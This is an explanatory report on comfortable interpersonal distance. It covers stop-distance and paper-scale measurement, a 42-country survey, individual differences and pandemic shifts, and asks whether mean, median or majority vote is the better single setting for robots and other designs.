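# Personalizing or aggregating preferences that differ across people and cultures, tested on interpersonal distance

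## The task, and how comfortable distance is measured

Comfortable distance is the distance at which a person is most at ease with a particular other person in a particular situation. It differs between people, sometimes by half a metre or more. Researchers in proxemics, the study of how people use physical space when they interact, have measured it since the middle of the twentieth century. Anyone who programs a delivery robot, places characters in a virtual world or sets out chairs in a waiting room has to choose how near a stranger comes to people whose preferences differ, often before meeting any of them.

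A person's ideal point is the value of a setting that they like best, and their satisfaction falls as the setting moves away from it in either direction. Someone whose ideal point is 90 cm will find a robot at 60 cm too near and a robot at 2 m awkwardly far away for a conversation. A person is crowded when the chosen distance is shorter than their ideal point.

A loss function states how bad it is to miss someone's ideal point by a given amount in a given direction. Let x be the ideal point and d the distance the designer picks. The simplest rule is |d − x|, under which a miss of 40 cm is twice as bad as a miss of 20 cm. Under the squared rule, (d − x)², it is four times as bad. A lopsided rule gives a loss of a(x − d) when the person is crowded and b(d − x) when the other stands too far away, with a > b if crowding is worse. Some evidence on which rule fits real people is given below.

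A designer can pick d in four broad ways. An average setting gives everybody the mean or median of the ideal points. A cautious default also gives everybody one value, but the designer chooses it to protect the people most easily crowded and judges it by its coverage, the share of people who are not crowded at that distance. A group-based guess starts each person at the average of their country or other group. Per-user adaptation sets each person's value from what they say or do. All four need data on where ideal points lie, and those data depend heavily on how the researcher asked.

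### Hall's zones and the felt boundary

The best-known figures come from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who coined the word proxemics. In 1966 he divided the space around a person into four zones: intimate (0 to 45 cm), personal (45 to 120 cm), social (120 to 365 cm) and public (365 to 762 cm). McCall (2024), in *Proxemics*, assigns the intimate zone to encounters that involve touch, the personal zone to family and friends, the social zone to acquaintances and strangers, and the public zone to speaking before a group. Hall set the limits mainly by which sensory impressions of another person are available and appropriate at each range.

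Hall's zones are too coarse for setting an actual distance, since the personal zone is 75 cm deep. Their limits also fit laboratory results rather loosely. Hall put dealings with strangers beyond 120 cm, but participants who choose where to stand for a talk with a stranger often stop at 60 to 100 cm.

Later researchers mostly dropped the zones and looked for the edge of personal space, which the sociologist Leslie Hayduk defined as an area "into which others cannot intrude without arousing discomfort". Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, insist on distinguishing personal space, which is felt, from interpersonal distance, the physical gap between people, which can be measured directly. Researchers can infer the felt boundary only from how people react when someone crosses it.

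They also doubt that the boundary is stable. People let friends closer than strangers and their own children closer than friends, and they want more room at work than at a party. Comfort also depends on cues other than distance. In a nearly empty airport lounge, a stranger who sits six feet away and faces you can be more intrusive than one who sits two seats along in the same row. Equilibrium theory, which dates from 1965, holds that distance, gaze and other cues together make up the intimacy of an encounter, so people who must stand close in a lift look away to compensate. McCall calls the support for the theory mixed, but the interdependence of the cues is well established. A person's ideal point therefore depends on who the other person is and on the setting, and a researcher who wants to measure it has to hold everything else constant.

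### The stop-distance test

The standard way to measure comfortable distance is the stop-distance test, in which someone approaches the participant, who says stop when they begin to feel uncomfortable. *Psychological and physiological evidence for an initial 'Rough Sketch' calculation* (Tootell, Zapetis and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical version. The participant stands still, facing an unfamiliar member of staff 3 m away. The experimenter asks the participant to say "okay" when the stranger reaches the distance they would normally keep when talking to someone they have just met. The stranger then walks up slowly with a neutral face while the two keep eye contact. At "okay" the stranger stops, and a second member of staff measures the gap between the tips of their shoes. In the active version, the participant walks toward the stranger instead. Each participant does both versions with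 a man and with a woman.

Details of the procedure vary between laboratories. In *Neural and behavioral alterations of a real-time interpersonal distance (IPD) development process*, Huang, Izumi and Suzukamo (2022) gave participants ten seconds to picture the most comfortable distance before anyone moved, measured distance with a laser ruler, and ran each trial three times.

What the stopping distance measures depends on the instruction. "Most comfortable", Huang and colleagues' wording, is meant to measure the ideal distance. "Where you would normally stand" measures a habit, which is probably close to the ideal. Other researchers have people stop the approach when they start to feel uncomfortable, which measures the closest distance they tolerate. Weng, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Chronic Low Back Pain With Personal Space Regulation*, measured both the habitual distance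 and the limit in a single approach. A stranger walked up to the distance the participant would normally keep from a stranger, then continued until the participant felt uncomfortable. Among 24 healthy adults in Shanghai, approached by someone of their own gender, the first distance averaged 61 cm and the second 32 cm.

A gap of almost 30 cm is large enough to spoil a design. A robot that stopped at 32 cm because a table headed "personal space" gave that figure would stand where the average person already objects. Studies do not always distinguish the two readings. In *Association between loneliness and hippocampal responses to dynamic social stimuli* (2025), participants stop the stranger once when "slightly uncomfortable" and again when "very uncomfortable", and the first stop also serves as the normal distance for a conversation with a new acquaintance.

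The direction of movement introduces a subtler bias. Nearly every version of the task starts at a large distance and reduces it, so participants first reach the outer edge of the range they find acceptable. To avoid this, *The relationship between interpersonal distance preference and estimation accuracy in autism* (2024) used video clips of strangers who either walked towards the viewer or backed away, so each participant reached the comfortable distance from both sides.

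### Paper scales, chairs, headsets and photographs

Unlike walking tests, paper scales don't need a room, a stranger or much staff time. In the most common design, the participant sees a circle with one figure at its centre and another on its rim. The participant imagines being the central figure and marks the line between the two at the point where the other's closeness would start to feel uncomfortable. Givon‐Benjio, Oren‐Yagoda and colleagues (2020) ran this design on a computer in *Biased distance estimation in social anxiety disorder*. Haim-Nachum, Sopp and colleagues (2024), in *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances*, put a moving version online and collected usable answers from 2,986 adults in 43 countries. Participants pressed the space bar to stop the approaching figure. Every trial lasted five seconds, so nobody could finish sooner by stopping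 the figure early.

A second design, used in a 42-country survey, shows a straight line from 0 to 220 cm with a human figure at each end. As *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* describes it, participants imagine being person A and rate how close person B could come while A still feels comfortable. Both designs measure the limit of comfortable distance by asking participants to imagine an encounter. Haim-Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in how well they can do this, which adds noise.

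Seat choice shows the distance people actually keep. Givon‐Benjio and colleagues told participants that an interview with a stranger was about to begin and led them to a room that held only the interviewer's chair. They apologised for the missing chair, asked participants to add one for themselves, and measured the gap between the two. All 87 participants said afterwards that they had believed in the interview. Other researchers count the empty seats between two people, which is a coarser measure. In *Virtually simulated interpersonal touch negatively affects perceived closeness and social affiliation*, the typical participant left either no seat or one, which would hide most of the differences a designer needs to see.

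A virtual stranger can walk at the same speed every time, and results from virtual reality carry over fairly well to real people. Tootell and colleagues tested the same 19 people with real strangers and with avatars, and the two sets of distances correlated at .73 when the stranger or avatar approached and .70 when the participant did. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line match, and 0 would mean no relation.) However, *Effects of appearance and gender on pre-touch proxemics in virtual reality* cites, as a warning for robot designers, an earlier comparison in which people kept farther from a virtual robot than from a physical one.

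The remaining approach is to note or photograph people talking in natural settings and work out the distances afterwards. *A Multimethod Assessment of Personal Space* presents this as the usual method for measuring actual behaviour. The distances are real rather than imagined, but they result from two people adjusting to each other, often around furniture, and may not match either person's ideal point. What people do unobserved can also differ from what they say. Stop-distance tests, silhouettes and paper scales can agree well with one another and still show no correlation with a disguised measurement of the same people. Haim-Nachum and colleagues, however, cite correlations of .52 to .76 between the circle task and real-life distances, which are high enough to rank people roughly but too low to set a distance in centimetres from a drawing.

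### How repeatable the answers are

The stop-distance test is unusually consistent within a single session for a psychological measure. Hayduk reviewed earlier studies and put the correlation between first and second measurements at about .81. *The anisotropy of personal space* (Welsch, von Castell and Hecht, 2019) reports correlations of .85 when the stranger approached and .94 when the participant did. Tootell and colleagues measured 30 people repeatedly in two sessions a few days apart and found a mean correlation between trials of .88 and a minimum of .76.

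Measurements of the distance people prefer become less consistent over longer intervals. Hecht, Welsch and colleagues (2019), in *The shape of personal space*, cite a test-retest reliability of .65 for prisoners retested after ten weeks. Haim-Nachum and colleagues cite .47 to .70 for the circle task over sixteen months. Some of the drop may reflect real changes in what people want.

These coefficients measure whether the same people come out near and far each time. They would not change if everybody stepped back by 20 cm on the second day. Variation in centimetres is more useful to a designer. In the study by Welsch and colleagues, the same person's stopping point varied by only 10 to 15 cm between repetitions, whether that person stood near or far. Distances vary more between people, and Tootell and colleagues report a standard deviation of 25 cm around a mean of 63 cm. They also found that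 people let the stranger come closer as they got used to the procedure. The average distance on the third approach was about 10% shorter than on the first and then levelled off, so a single hurried measurement will tend to overstate the distance someone wants.

### Why published averages run from 35 cm to over 120 cm

Single laboratories get steady results, so the disagreement between laboratories seems odd. Welsch and colleagues list published averages from about 35 cm to more than 120 cm, and call the shortest average strange. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers asked participants and which points they measured between.

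| Study | What the participant judged | Measured between | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Where a stranger's approach becomes uncomfortable | Toes | 32 cm |
| Weng and colleagues | Distance normally kept from a stranger | Toes | 61 cm |
| Tootell and colleagues | Normal distance for talking to someone new (participant walks) | Shoe tips | 63 cm |
| Welsch and colleagues | Comfortable distance for asking a stranger the way | Body centres | 88 cm |
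| Hecht and colleagues | Most comfortable distance for asking the way | Body centres | 100 cm |
| *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* | Nearest a stranger could come in comfort (Croatia) | Figures on a paper scale | 109 cm |

The way distance was measured accounts for a good part of the difference. Welsch and colleagues took the middle of the foot as the centre of the body. Compared with measuring between shoe tips, that adds half a shoe length for each person, or roughly 25 to 30 cm in all. Adding this to the 63 cm from Tootell and colleagues gives 88 to 93 cm. Welsch and colleagues report 88 cm, so the two laboratories may well have found the same distance.

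The wording matters about as much. The two rows from Weng and colleagues show this, because both come from the same people and the same method of measurement. But wording cannot explain every small figure. For the 35 cm average, Welsch and colleagues cite Ashton and Shaw (1980), *Empirical investigations of a reconceptualized personal space*. That study defined personal space as the area in which the presence of others evokes any feeling, including pleasant ones, and such a broad definition should give a larger area.

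Who approaches whom has a smaller and less certain effect. Iachini, Coello and colleagues (2014), in *Body Space in Social Interactions*, found that people wanted more room when they stood still than when they walked, and Tootell and colleagues found the same. In the healthy group that Weng and colleagues tested, the difference was about 6 cm. Welsch and colleagues found no difference, and suggest that their participants had grown used to the stranger during an hour of trials.

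Measured distance also depends on who the other person is. Participants in the study by Hecht and colleagues stood 1.00 m from a person in front of them and 1.24 m from a mannequin with glass eyes. Huang and colleagues found that students kept farther from a teacher than from a fellow student. On the paper scale, Croatian participants averaged 109 cm for a stranger, 90 cm for an acquaintance and 76 cm for someone close. Results also vary with the sample. Patients with chronic back pain kept 82 cm from a stranger, while healthy people kept 61 cm, and two of the three studies that Welsch and colleagues cite for averages above 120 cm concerned psychiatric patients. Anyone using a distance from this literature should first check the instruction, the points of measurement and the people who took part.

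### What a miss costs

Welsch and colleagues also measured the loss function. They stood 24 students at 15 distances from a stranger, between 40 and 250 cm, and asked them to imagine that they were in an unfamiliar city and needed directions. Participants wore a blindfold while one of the two moved into position, then looked and rated the distance from −100 (unbearably close) through 0 (ideal) to +100 (unbearably far). In case politeness was affecting the ratings, participants answered in one block with a joystick, so that the stranger could not tell what rating they gave, but this made no difference.

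Discomfort rose in a straight line on both sides, but more steeply on the near side, by 1.35 points for each centimetre too close and 0.46 for each centimetre too far. Being 20 cm too close added about 27 points of discomfort, and being 20 cm too far added about 9, a ratio of nearly three to one. Standardising the scores and fitting both sides together reduced the ratio to 1.66, so it is clearer that the near side is steeper than by exactly how much. The shortest distance that caused no discomfort averaged 88 cm, the same as the stopping point in the stop-distance test. This supports treating the stopping point as an ideal point when the instruction is about comfort.

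Each person's ratings formed a V, with the point at a different distance for different people. Averaging the ratings of all 24 people rounded off the bottom into a gentle valley between about 85 and 100 cm, which made people look more tolerant of small deviations from their preferred distance than their individual ratings showed. The test might have missed any tolerance narrower than its 15 cm steps.

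Studies disagree about the far side of the V. Tootell and colleagues placed a stranger at 25%, 50%, 100%, 200% and 400% of each participant's own stop distance. They recorded the participant's ratings of statements such as "I want to move away", along with skin conductance, a sign of arousal. Both measures climbed steeply at close range and stayed flat from the stop distance outwards. Tootell and colleagues suggest that context or instructions may explain the disagreement. Their questions seem the most likely cause, because a person who found a stranger too far away for a conversation would agree with none of the statements. Participants also had no conversation to hold, so they may not have found any distance too far. The same data favour thinking in terms of ideal points, because a single curve missed the average ratings by about 10% when distance was a fraction of each person's own stop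 distance, and by 29% when it was in centimetres.

Distance is a good measure for studying how to serve people who want different things. Every preference and every setting is a number on the same scale, so "too near" and "too far" have a plain meaning. Feedback is quick, since a person can respond to an avatar approaching at 10 cm a second from 3 m away in under half a minute. No extreme value solves the problem, because even if standing far away caused no discomfort, a robot that kept 4 m from everybody could not hand anyone a cup. Distance doesn't capture everything, though, since a robot at the right distance can still face people in a way that makes them want to step back.

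## How much comfortable distance differs between countries and between individuals

Most of what is known about national differences in comfortable distance comes from one large survey. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, questioned 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries during 2013. Many earlier cross-cultural studies had compared foreign and native students at American universities, and none had covered Africa. For this survey, local researchers recruited adults from the community through advertisements, personal contacts and visits to shopping malls. Participants were 17 to 88 years old, with an average age of 39.

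Each participant marked the 0 to 220 cm paper scale described above three times, once each for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close. The researchers chose a drawing because it needs little translation. The answers are imagined limits of comfort, not ideal points. Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that the words "close person" may themselves prompt a short distance, and that three answers on one questionnaire may influence each other.

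### Country averages

The average comfortable distance from a stranger ranges from about 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania. Jarrett (2017), in *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*, puts England near the middle, at roughly 1 m. The survey article shows these averages only as points on a chart, so most of the figures in circulation are estimates read from it. For the United States, MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* gives 35 inches (89 cm), while Lifehacker Australia gives 95 cm. Gokmen, Turen and colleagues (2020), in *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19*, measured the chart in a graphics program to get numbers for a regression. Errors of a few centimetres are small compared with the 60 cm range, but they are enough to change the order of the countries in the middle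 of the list.

Sampling also makes the national averages uncertain. The Romanian average comes from 56 people, 48 of them women. If Romanians differ from one another about as much as Croatians do, that average has a margin of error of about 8 cm in either direction from chance alone. None of the national samples was random, so even the larger ones may not represent their countries well.

Countries rank similarly on distance from strangers and from acquaintances (a correlation of .69), but their order for close relationships is rather different (a correlation of only .38 with distance from strangers). Romanians kept the longest distance from strangers but one of the shortest from close people, at about 50 cm. Norwegians ranked in the middle for strangers and had the shortest distance for close people, about 40 cm. Hungarians kept close people at about 75 cm, according to Quartz's *Researchers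 quantified how close is too close to get to another person*, and Saudis kept them farther away than Argentinians kept strangers. It's therefore misleading to describe a whole country as distant or close.

### Age, gender and temperature

Sorokowska and colleagues looked for predictors of preferred distance with a multilevel model, a regression that accounts for similarities among people from the same country. Age and gender mattered very little. Women wanted 3.7 cm more than men from a stranger and 2.7 cm more from an acquaintance, with no reliable difference for close people. Each extra year of age added 0.08 cm to the distance people wanted from acquaintances and from close people, or 4 cm over fifty years. Age had no reliable effect on the distance they wanted from strangers. These differences are all smaller than the 10 to 15 cm by which one person's stopping point varies from trial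 to trial.

The direction of the gender difference is uncertain. Most earlier studies found that women prefer shorter distances than men, and Layden, Cacioppo and Cacioppo (2018), in *Loneliness predicts a preference for larger interpersonal distance within intimate space*, found the same in two American samples. The 42-country questionnaire did not state the sex of the approaching person, so women who pictured a strange man may have marked a longer distance than they would have for a strange woman. The 3.7 cm gap is also an average across countries, and the gap was especially large in Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, among others.

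Temperature had a larger effect, and its direction depended on the relationship. For every extra degree Celsius of average annual temperature, people let strangers come 0.82 cm nearer and kept intimates 1.27 cm farther away. The model predicts that people in a country averaging 25 °C let strangers come 16 cm nearer, and keep intimates 25 cm farther away, than people in a country averaging 5 °C. Sorokowska and colleagues suggest that warmth makes people feel socially closer, and that people in cold countries may stay near their intimates to offset the cold. They also suggest that infections, which are more common in hot climates, discourage close contact within families. However, their own measures of parasite stress did not predict distance, which counts somewhat against the infection explanation.

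National development, population growth and a measure of how strongly people favour their own group had no reliable effect either. The model estimated six national effects from only 42 countries, and many other things vary with climate. Sorokowska and colleagues call their work exploratory, and the temperature results are best treated as exploratory too.

### Contact and noncontact cultures

Hall had proposed a simpler account of national differences, dividing cultures into contact cultures, whose members stand close together and touch often, and noncontact cultures, whose members do neither. He classified southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries as contact, and North America, northern Europe and Asia as noncontact.

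Lonely Planet lists the ten countries at each end of the survey's ranking for strangers:

| Ten nearest (nearest first) | Ten farthest (farthest first) |
|---|---|
| Argentina | Romania |
| Peru | Hungary |
| Bulgaria | Saudi Arabia |
| Ukraine | Turkey |
| Austria | Uganda |
| Slovakia | Pakistan |
| Russia | Estonia |
| Greece | Colombia |
| Serbia | Hong Kong |
| Italy | China |

Ten of these twenty belong fairly clearly to one of Hall's regions, and eight of the ten are where he would have expected them. Argentina, Peru, Greece and Italy are among the countries with the shortest distances, and Estonia, Pakistan, Hong Kong and China are among those with the longest. The two exceptions are Colombia and Saudi Arabia. This is better than Hall's critics might expect, but a crude division is most likely to hold at the extremes. The United States, which Hall counted as noncontact, had the thirteenth-shortest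 distance of the 42 countries.

Hall's scheme fails mainly on the countries it does not clearly classify, most of them in central and eastern Europe. Romanians kept the longest distance from strangers and Bulgarians the third shortest, although their countries share a border. Austria and Hungary, also neighbours, are at opposite ends of the list too, so no division by region can reproduce the pattern.

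In Sorokowska and colleagues' survey, Saudis wanted more than 120 cm between themselves and a stranger, while Americans wanted 89 to 95 cm. This conflicts with the common advice, repeated in the MIT Press Reader's *Proxemics 101*, that people stand closer in the Middle East than in the United States. More than half of the Saudi participants were women, and the gender gap there was unusually large, so two Saudi men in conversation may well stand closer than the national average suggests. Sorokowska and colleagues also asked participants to imagine an interaction, whereas earlier researchers had watched people interact. The survey doesn't show that the older observations were wrong, but it is a good reason not to program a robot with them.

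### Why 135.1 cm is probably not an average

Sorokowska and colleagues report overall averages of 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close people. The 135 cm figure is very probably not the world's preferred distance from a stranger, because all three numbers match the intercepts in the article's regression results (135.14, 91.72 and 31.85).

An intercept is the value a regression predicts when every predictor equals zero. Here that would mean a person aged 0 in a country with an average temperature of zero and a score of zero on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy that runs from 0 to 1, and no such country exists. An intercept equals the sample average only if the researchers first subtract each predictor's average from its values, and the standard errors suggest they did not. The intercept for strangers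 has a standard error of 27 cm, whereas an average over nearly 9,000 people in 42 countries should be accurate to within a few centimetres.

The clearest sign of a mix-up is the overall average of 31.9 cm for close people. An overall average cannot be lower than every country's average, and the shortest of those was Norway's, at about 40 cm.

The country averages for strangers are also too low for a mean of 135 cm. England lies near the middle at about 1 m, so about half the countries are at or below that. Even if the rest all matched Romania's 140 cm, the average across countries would be at most about 120 cm. In *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*, Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021), including two of the survey's original authors, re-examined the same data for 20 European countries. They found that only about half of these countries had averages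 near or above 100 cm for strangers, and only Hungary and Estonia exceeded 100 cm for acquaintances.

The regression has an intercept of 135 cm, but with realistic values it predicts a distance close to the country averages. The coefficient for the Human Development Index is −34.13, so an index of 0.8 subtracts 27 cm. An average temperature of 15 °C subtracts another 12 cm, population growth of 1% a year adds 5 cm, and an age of 39 adds 1 cm. The result is about 102 cm, though this rough calculation leaves out gender and the terms for parasites and group favouritism. If a single figure is needed from the survey, about 1 m is therefore a better choice than the intercept. A default of 135 cm would put a robot farther from strangers than the average respondent in nearly every country asked for.

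### How much of the variation lies between countries

A range of 60 cm between countries sounds large, but its importance depends on how much people differ within each country. Statisticians split the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, into two parts:

total variance = between-group variance + within-group variance

The between-group variance is the variance of the group averages around the overall average, with each group weighted by its size. The within-group variance is the average of the variances inside the groups. The between-group share is the between-group variance divided by the total variance. It is 1 if people within each country all want the same distance, and 0 if all countries have the same average. A designer who uses country to predict the distance someone wants can account for only the between-group variance.

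The survey article charts the country averages but gives no standard deviations within countries, so it doesn't show how much of the variation lies between countries and how much within them. It also doesn't show whether Romanians agree with one another more than Argentinians do, or whether the distributions are skewed. For Croatia, *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reprints the standard deviation among the 614 participants, which for strangers was 28.7 cm around an average of 109 cm. If the answers followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the Croatians answered between 80 and 138 cm, an interval almost as wide as the whole range of country averages from Argentina to Romania.

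A rough estimate of the share is possible if one is willing to guess. In a normal distribution, the largest and smallest of 42 values typically lie about 4.4 standard deviations apart. A range of 60 cm therefore suggests that country averages have a standard deviation of about 14 cm and a variance of about 196. The share then depends on the spread inside a typical country:

| Assumed standard deviation within countries | Between-country share |
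|---|---|
| 14 cm | 50% |
| 20 cm | 33% |
| 28.7 cm (as in Croatia) | 19% |
| 40 cm | 11% |

If Croatia is typical, differences between countries account for about a fifth of the variation in how near people would let a stranger come, and differences between people in the same country account for the rest. Data from one country is weak evidence about the other 41, but laboratory studies of people from one place found similar variation between individuals. For example, Tootell and colleagues found a standard deviation of 25 cm in a walking test.

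People who mark the paper scale carelessly add to the variance within countries even if their preferences are ordinary, so the true share of variance between countries may be higher than a fifth. If 30% of the Croatian variance were this kind of noise, the share would rise to about 25%. But small samples, and any national differences in how people read the scale, exaggerate the differences between countries and make the estimated share too high.

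The same arithmetic shows that age and gender explain little of the variation. A gap of 3.7 cm between equal numbers of men and women produces a between-group variance of about 3.4, which is less than half of one percent of the variance of 826 within Croatia. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* also reports that in a 2020 Croatian survey, gender, age, household size, settlement size and living on an island together explained only 3% of the variation in distance from strangers.

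### Autism, loneliness, anxiety and brain damage

If most of the variation lies within countries, it would help to know which personal characteristics are associated with it. Autism has one of the larger reported effects. Farkas, Pesthy and colleagues (2023), in *Altered interpersonal distance regulation in autism spectrum disorder*, ran a stop-distance test in Budapest with 22 autistic adults and 21 others of similar age, gender and education. The autistic participants kept 104 cm on average and the others 68 cm. The 36 cm difference is more than half the gap between Argentina and Romania, but with so few participants, its 95% confidence interval runs from 12 to 60 cm.

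The autistic participants also differed more from one another, with a standard deviation of 47 cm compared with 29 cm in the other group. If both groups followed bell curves, more than one in five autistic participants would prefer a shorter distance than the average person in the other group. Earlier findings on the direction of the difference are mixed. Some studies of autistic children and teenagers found longer preferred distances, others found shorter ones, and a stop-distance study of adults found no difference.

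One of the conflicting results comes from Japan, where autistic teenagers kept shorter distances than their peers. Their distances were similar to those in other studies, but their peers kept 130 to 150 cm, which is unusually far. Farkas and colleagues wonder whether non-autistic people absorb the local rule for distance more fully than autistic people do. If so, autistic people's distances would vary less between countries, and could be longer than their peers' in one country and shorter in another. This is speculative, but it would mean that adding a fixed number of centimetres could not correct for autism.

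Loneliness affects distance more narrowly. In two studies, of 156 and 405 Americans, Layden and colleagues asked how near different kinds of people would have to come to make participants uncomfortable. Participants chose from broad categories, ranging from "no distance" to 2.5 feet or more. Lonelier people wanted more room from their intimates, with odds ratios of 2.62 in the first study and 2.00 in the second. (An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of choosing a farther category doubled with each one-unit increase in the model's measure of loneliness.) Having fewer close relationships did not explain the result. Loneliness did not reliably predict the distance people wanted from friends, members of their groups or strangers, so it is of little use for setting a delivery robot's distance from people.

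Jarrett states that people with more social anxiety prefer greater distances, but gives no figures. Farkas and colleagues found a weak link between general anxiety and distance in their autistic participants, but it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In the first study by Layden and colleagues, general anxiety did not improve the prediction of distance once the model included loneliness and gender. Neither team measured social anxiety specifically, so these results don't contradict Jarrett, but they give no basis for deciding how many centimetres to adjust a distance for social anxiety.

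The most extreme individual differences come from patients with brain damage. A woman known as SM has a rare genetic disease that destroyed both of her amygdalae, small structures in the temporal lobes that help process threat and emotion. She kept 34 cm from an experimenter, about half the usual distance, and felt no discomfort when people came near. *Personal space regulation is affected by unilateral temporal lesions beyond the amygdala* (Dureux, Zigiotto and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of three men after surgery on one temporal lobe. All three kept shorter distances than ten healthy men of similar age and education. One, whose amygdala was intact, never stopped the faces that approached him in virtual reality because none made him uncomfortable.

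The healthy men also adjusted their distance to the expression on the approaching face. The patients did not, although they could tell an angry face from a happy one. Sensing discomfort at close range therefore seems to depend on a network wider than the amygdala. Dureux and colleagues tested only three patients, and they tested them in Italy and the healthy men in France, so part of the difference between the groups could be a difference between countries.

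### How the pandemic changed comfortable distance

The COVID-19 pandemic changed preferred distances by more than most countries differ from each other. *COVID-19 and social distancing* (Croy, Avsec and colleagues, 2024) compared two international surveys with nearly 14,000 responses between them, one from two years before the pandemic and one from May and June 2021. Preferred distances rose by 54%, with increases in every country and for every kind of relationship, and larger increases among people who considered themselves vulnerable to disease. Infection rates were fairly low during the second survey, so the change was more than a reaction to the worst weeks of the pandemic. Surprisingly, people also reported touching others more often than in the first survey.

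The Croatian figures show what such a change does to a distribution. In April and May 2020, under one of the strictest lockdowns anywhere, 684 Croatians filled in the same paper scale online:

| Person approaching | 2013 average (SD) | 2020 average (SD) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 109 cm (29) | 142 cm (56) | 31% |
| Acquaintance | 90 cm (24) | 112 cm (55) | 25% |
| Close person | 76 cm (24) | 83 cm (63) | 10% |

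In the later sample, the average Croatian wanted as much distance from a stranger as the average Romanian had in 2013. The two Croatian samples contained different people, and the later one had many more women and islanders. The extra women could explain only about 1 cm of the increase, based on the gender gap in the 42-country survey. Recruitment through social media may have contributed more, if worried people were more willing to take part.

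The standard deviation of people's preferred distance from strangers rose from 29 to 56 cm. It would have reached only about 38 cm if everyone had multiplied their distance by 1.31, so preferences became more varied as well as larger, unless the online format made the answers noisier. Fear of germs and anxiety about COVID-19 were the strongest predictors of who wanted more room. Demographic facts alone explained 3% of the variation, and adding such attitudes raised this to 15%.

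With a 54% rise, a person who wanted 90 cm before the pandemic would have wanted 139 cm. The distance a device stored for that person in 2019 would have been about half a metre too short in 2021. The 2013 country averages may be out of date for the same reason. The surveys date from 2020 and 2021, so they don't show whether people have since gone back to their old distances.

### An example population

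The real distributions are not known well enough for exact comparisons between ways of setting a distance, so this report uses an example population simple enough to calculate by hand. It has two groups of equal size. Ideal points are normally distributed around 80 cm in one group and around 140 cm in the other, with a standard deviation of 30 cm in each.

The two averages are close to the survey's extremes, Argentina and Romania. They come from a question about the nearest comfortable distance, but the example treats them as ideal points. The 30 cm spread is invented. It is close to the Croatian figure, but no measurements show that Argentina and Romania have the same spread.

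The overall average is 110 cm, and each group's average lies 30 cm from it, so the between-group variance is 30² = 900. The within-group variance is also 30² = 900. The total variance is 1,800, half of which is between groups. The standard deviation of the whole population is the square root of 1,800, or about 42 cm.

The groups overlap even though their averages are 60 cm apart. About 16% of the nearer group have ideal points above 110 cm, and about 16% of the farther group have ideal points below it. If we draw one person at random from each group, the person from the nearer group will want more room than the other about 8% of the time.

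The example favors any method that relies on groups, because a share of one half makes group membership far more informative than the rough estimate of one fifth for real countries. For a share of one fifth with the same spread, the averages would have to be 95 and 125 cm, only 30 cm apart. A person from the group that prefers to stand closer would then want more room than a person from the other group about 24% of the time.

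## Setting one distance at the average

The average setting can be either the mean or the median of the ideal points, and the loss function determines which is better.

### Mean or median

Suppose five people have ideal points of 60, 70, 90, 100 and 180 cm. Their mean is 100 cm. Their median, the value with as many people below it as above it, is 90 cm.

Under the squared rule, the mean gives the lowest total loss. The total is Σ(d − x)², and its slope as d changes is 2Σ(d − x), which is zero only where the misses above and below cancel out. That point is the mean. The same algebra shows what it costs to choose any other distance:

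average squared miss = variance of the ideal points + (d − mean)²

No choice of d can reduce the first term. The second is zero when d equals the mean and grows with the square of the difference between d and the mean. For the five people, the total squared miss is 9,000 at 100 cm and 9,500 at 90 cm.

Under the absolute rule, the median is best. If the designer increases d by 1 cm, the miss shrinks by 1 cm for everyone who wants more room and grows by 1 cm for everyone else. The increase lowers the total miss as long as more people want a distance above d than below it, which stops being true at the median. For the five people, the total absolute miss is 150 cm at 90 cm and 160 cm at 100 cm.

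Extreme answers also affect the mean more than the median. If the person at 180 cm says 230 cm instead, the mean rises to 110 cm and the median stays the same. People who want a lot of room can therefore raise the mean, but not the median, by exaggerating.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that anyone who wants a single number should specify the loss function first. In his simulation, one forecaster knew how a volatile asset price was generated and predicted its true mean every day, while another always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the first did better on squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the second did slightly better on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) because the median price was less than half the mean.

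In the ratings that Welsch and colleagues collected, discomfort rose in a straight line on each side of the ideal distance, which favours the median over the mean. It rose more steeply on the near side, which is a reason to set the distance above the median. The choice between mean and median matters most when ideal points are skewed. In the 2020 Croatian survey, preferred distance from a close person averaged 83 cm with a standard deviation of 63 cm. A bell curve with those figures would put about 9% of people below zero, so the preferences can't have followed one. There was probably a long tail of people who wanted a lot of room, which would pull the mean above the median.

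### What a majority vote would choose

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that a majority vote also leads to the median if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter has one ideal point and likes a setting less the farther it is from that point in either direction.

In a vote between the median and any longer distance, everyone whose ideal point is at or below the median votes for the median, because the longer distance is farther from what they want. With an odd number of voters, these people are a majority. By the same reasoning, the median beats any shorter distance. Among the five people above, 90 cm beats 100 cm by three votes to two.

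The proof does not depend on how steeply satisfaction falls, or on whether it falls faster on the near side. The median therefore wins the vote even when another distance would give a lower total loss. An even number of voters can produce ties. In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin showed how to avoid them by adding a "phantom" voter whose preferences are fixed in advance. For example, a household of four could add a permanent vote for 1 m.

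Black's result may seem to conflict with the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions Arrow imposed on any method of combining individual rankings into a collective one. The method must accept every possible set of rankings and always produce a consistent order. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. No single person may dictate the result, and the collective order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, no method meets all these conditions.

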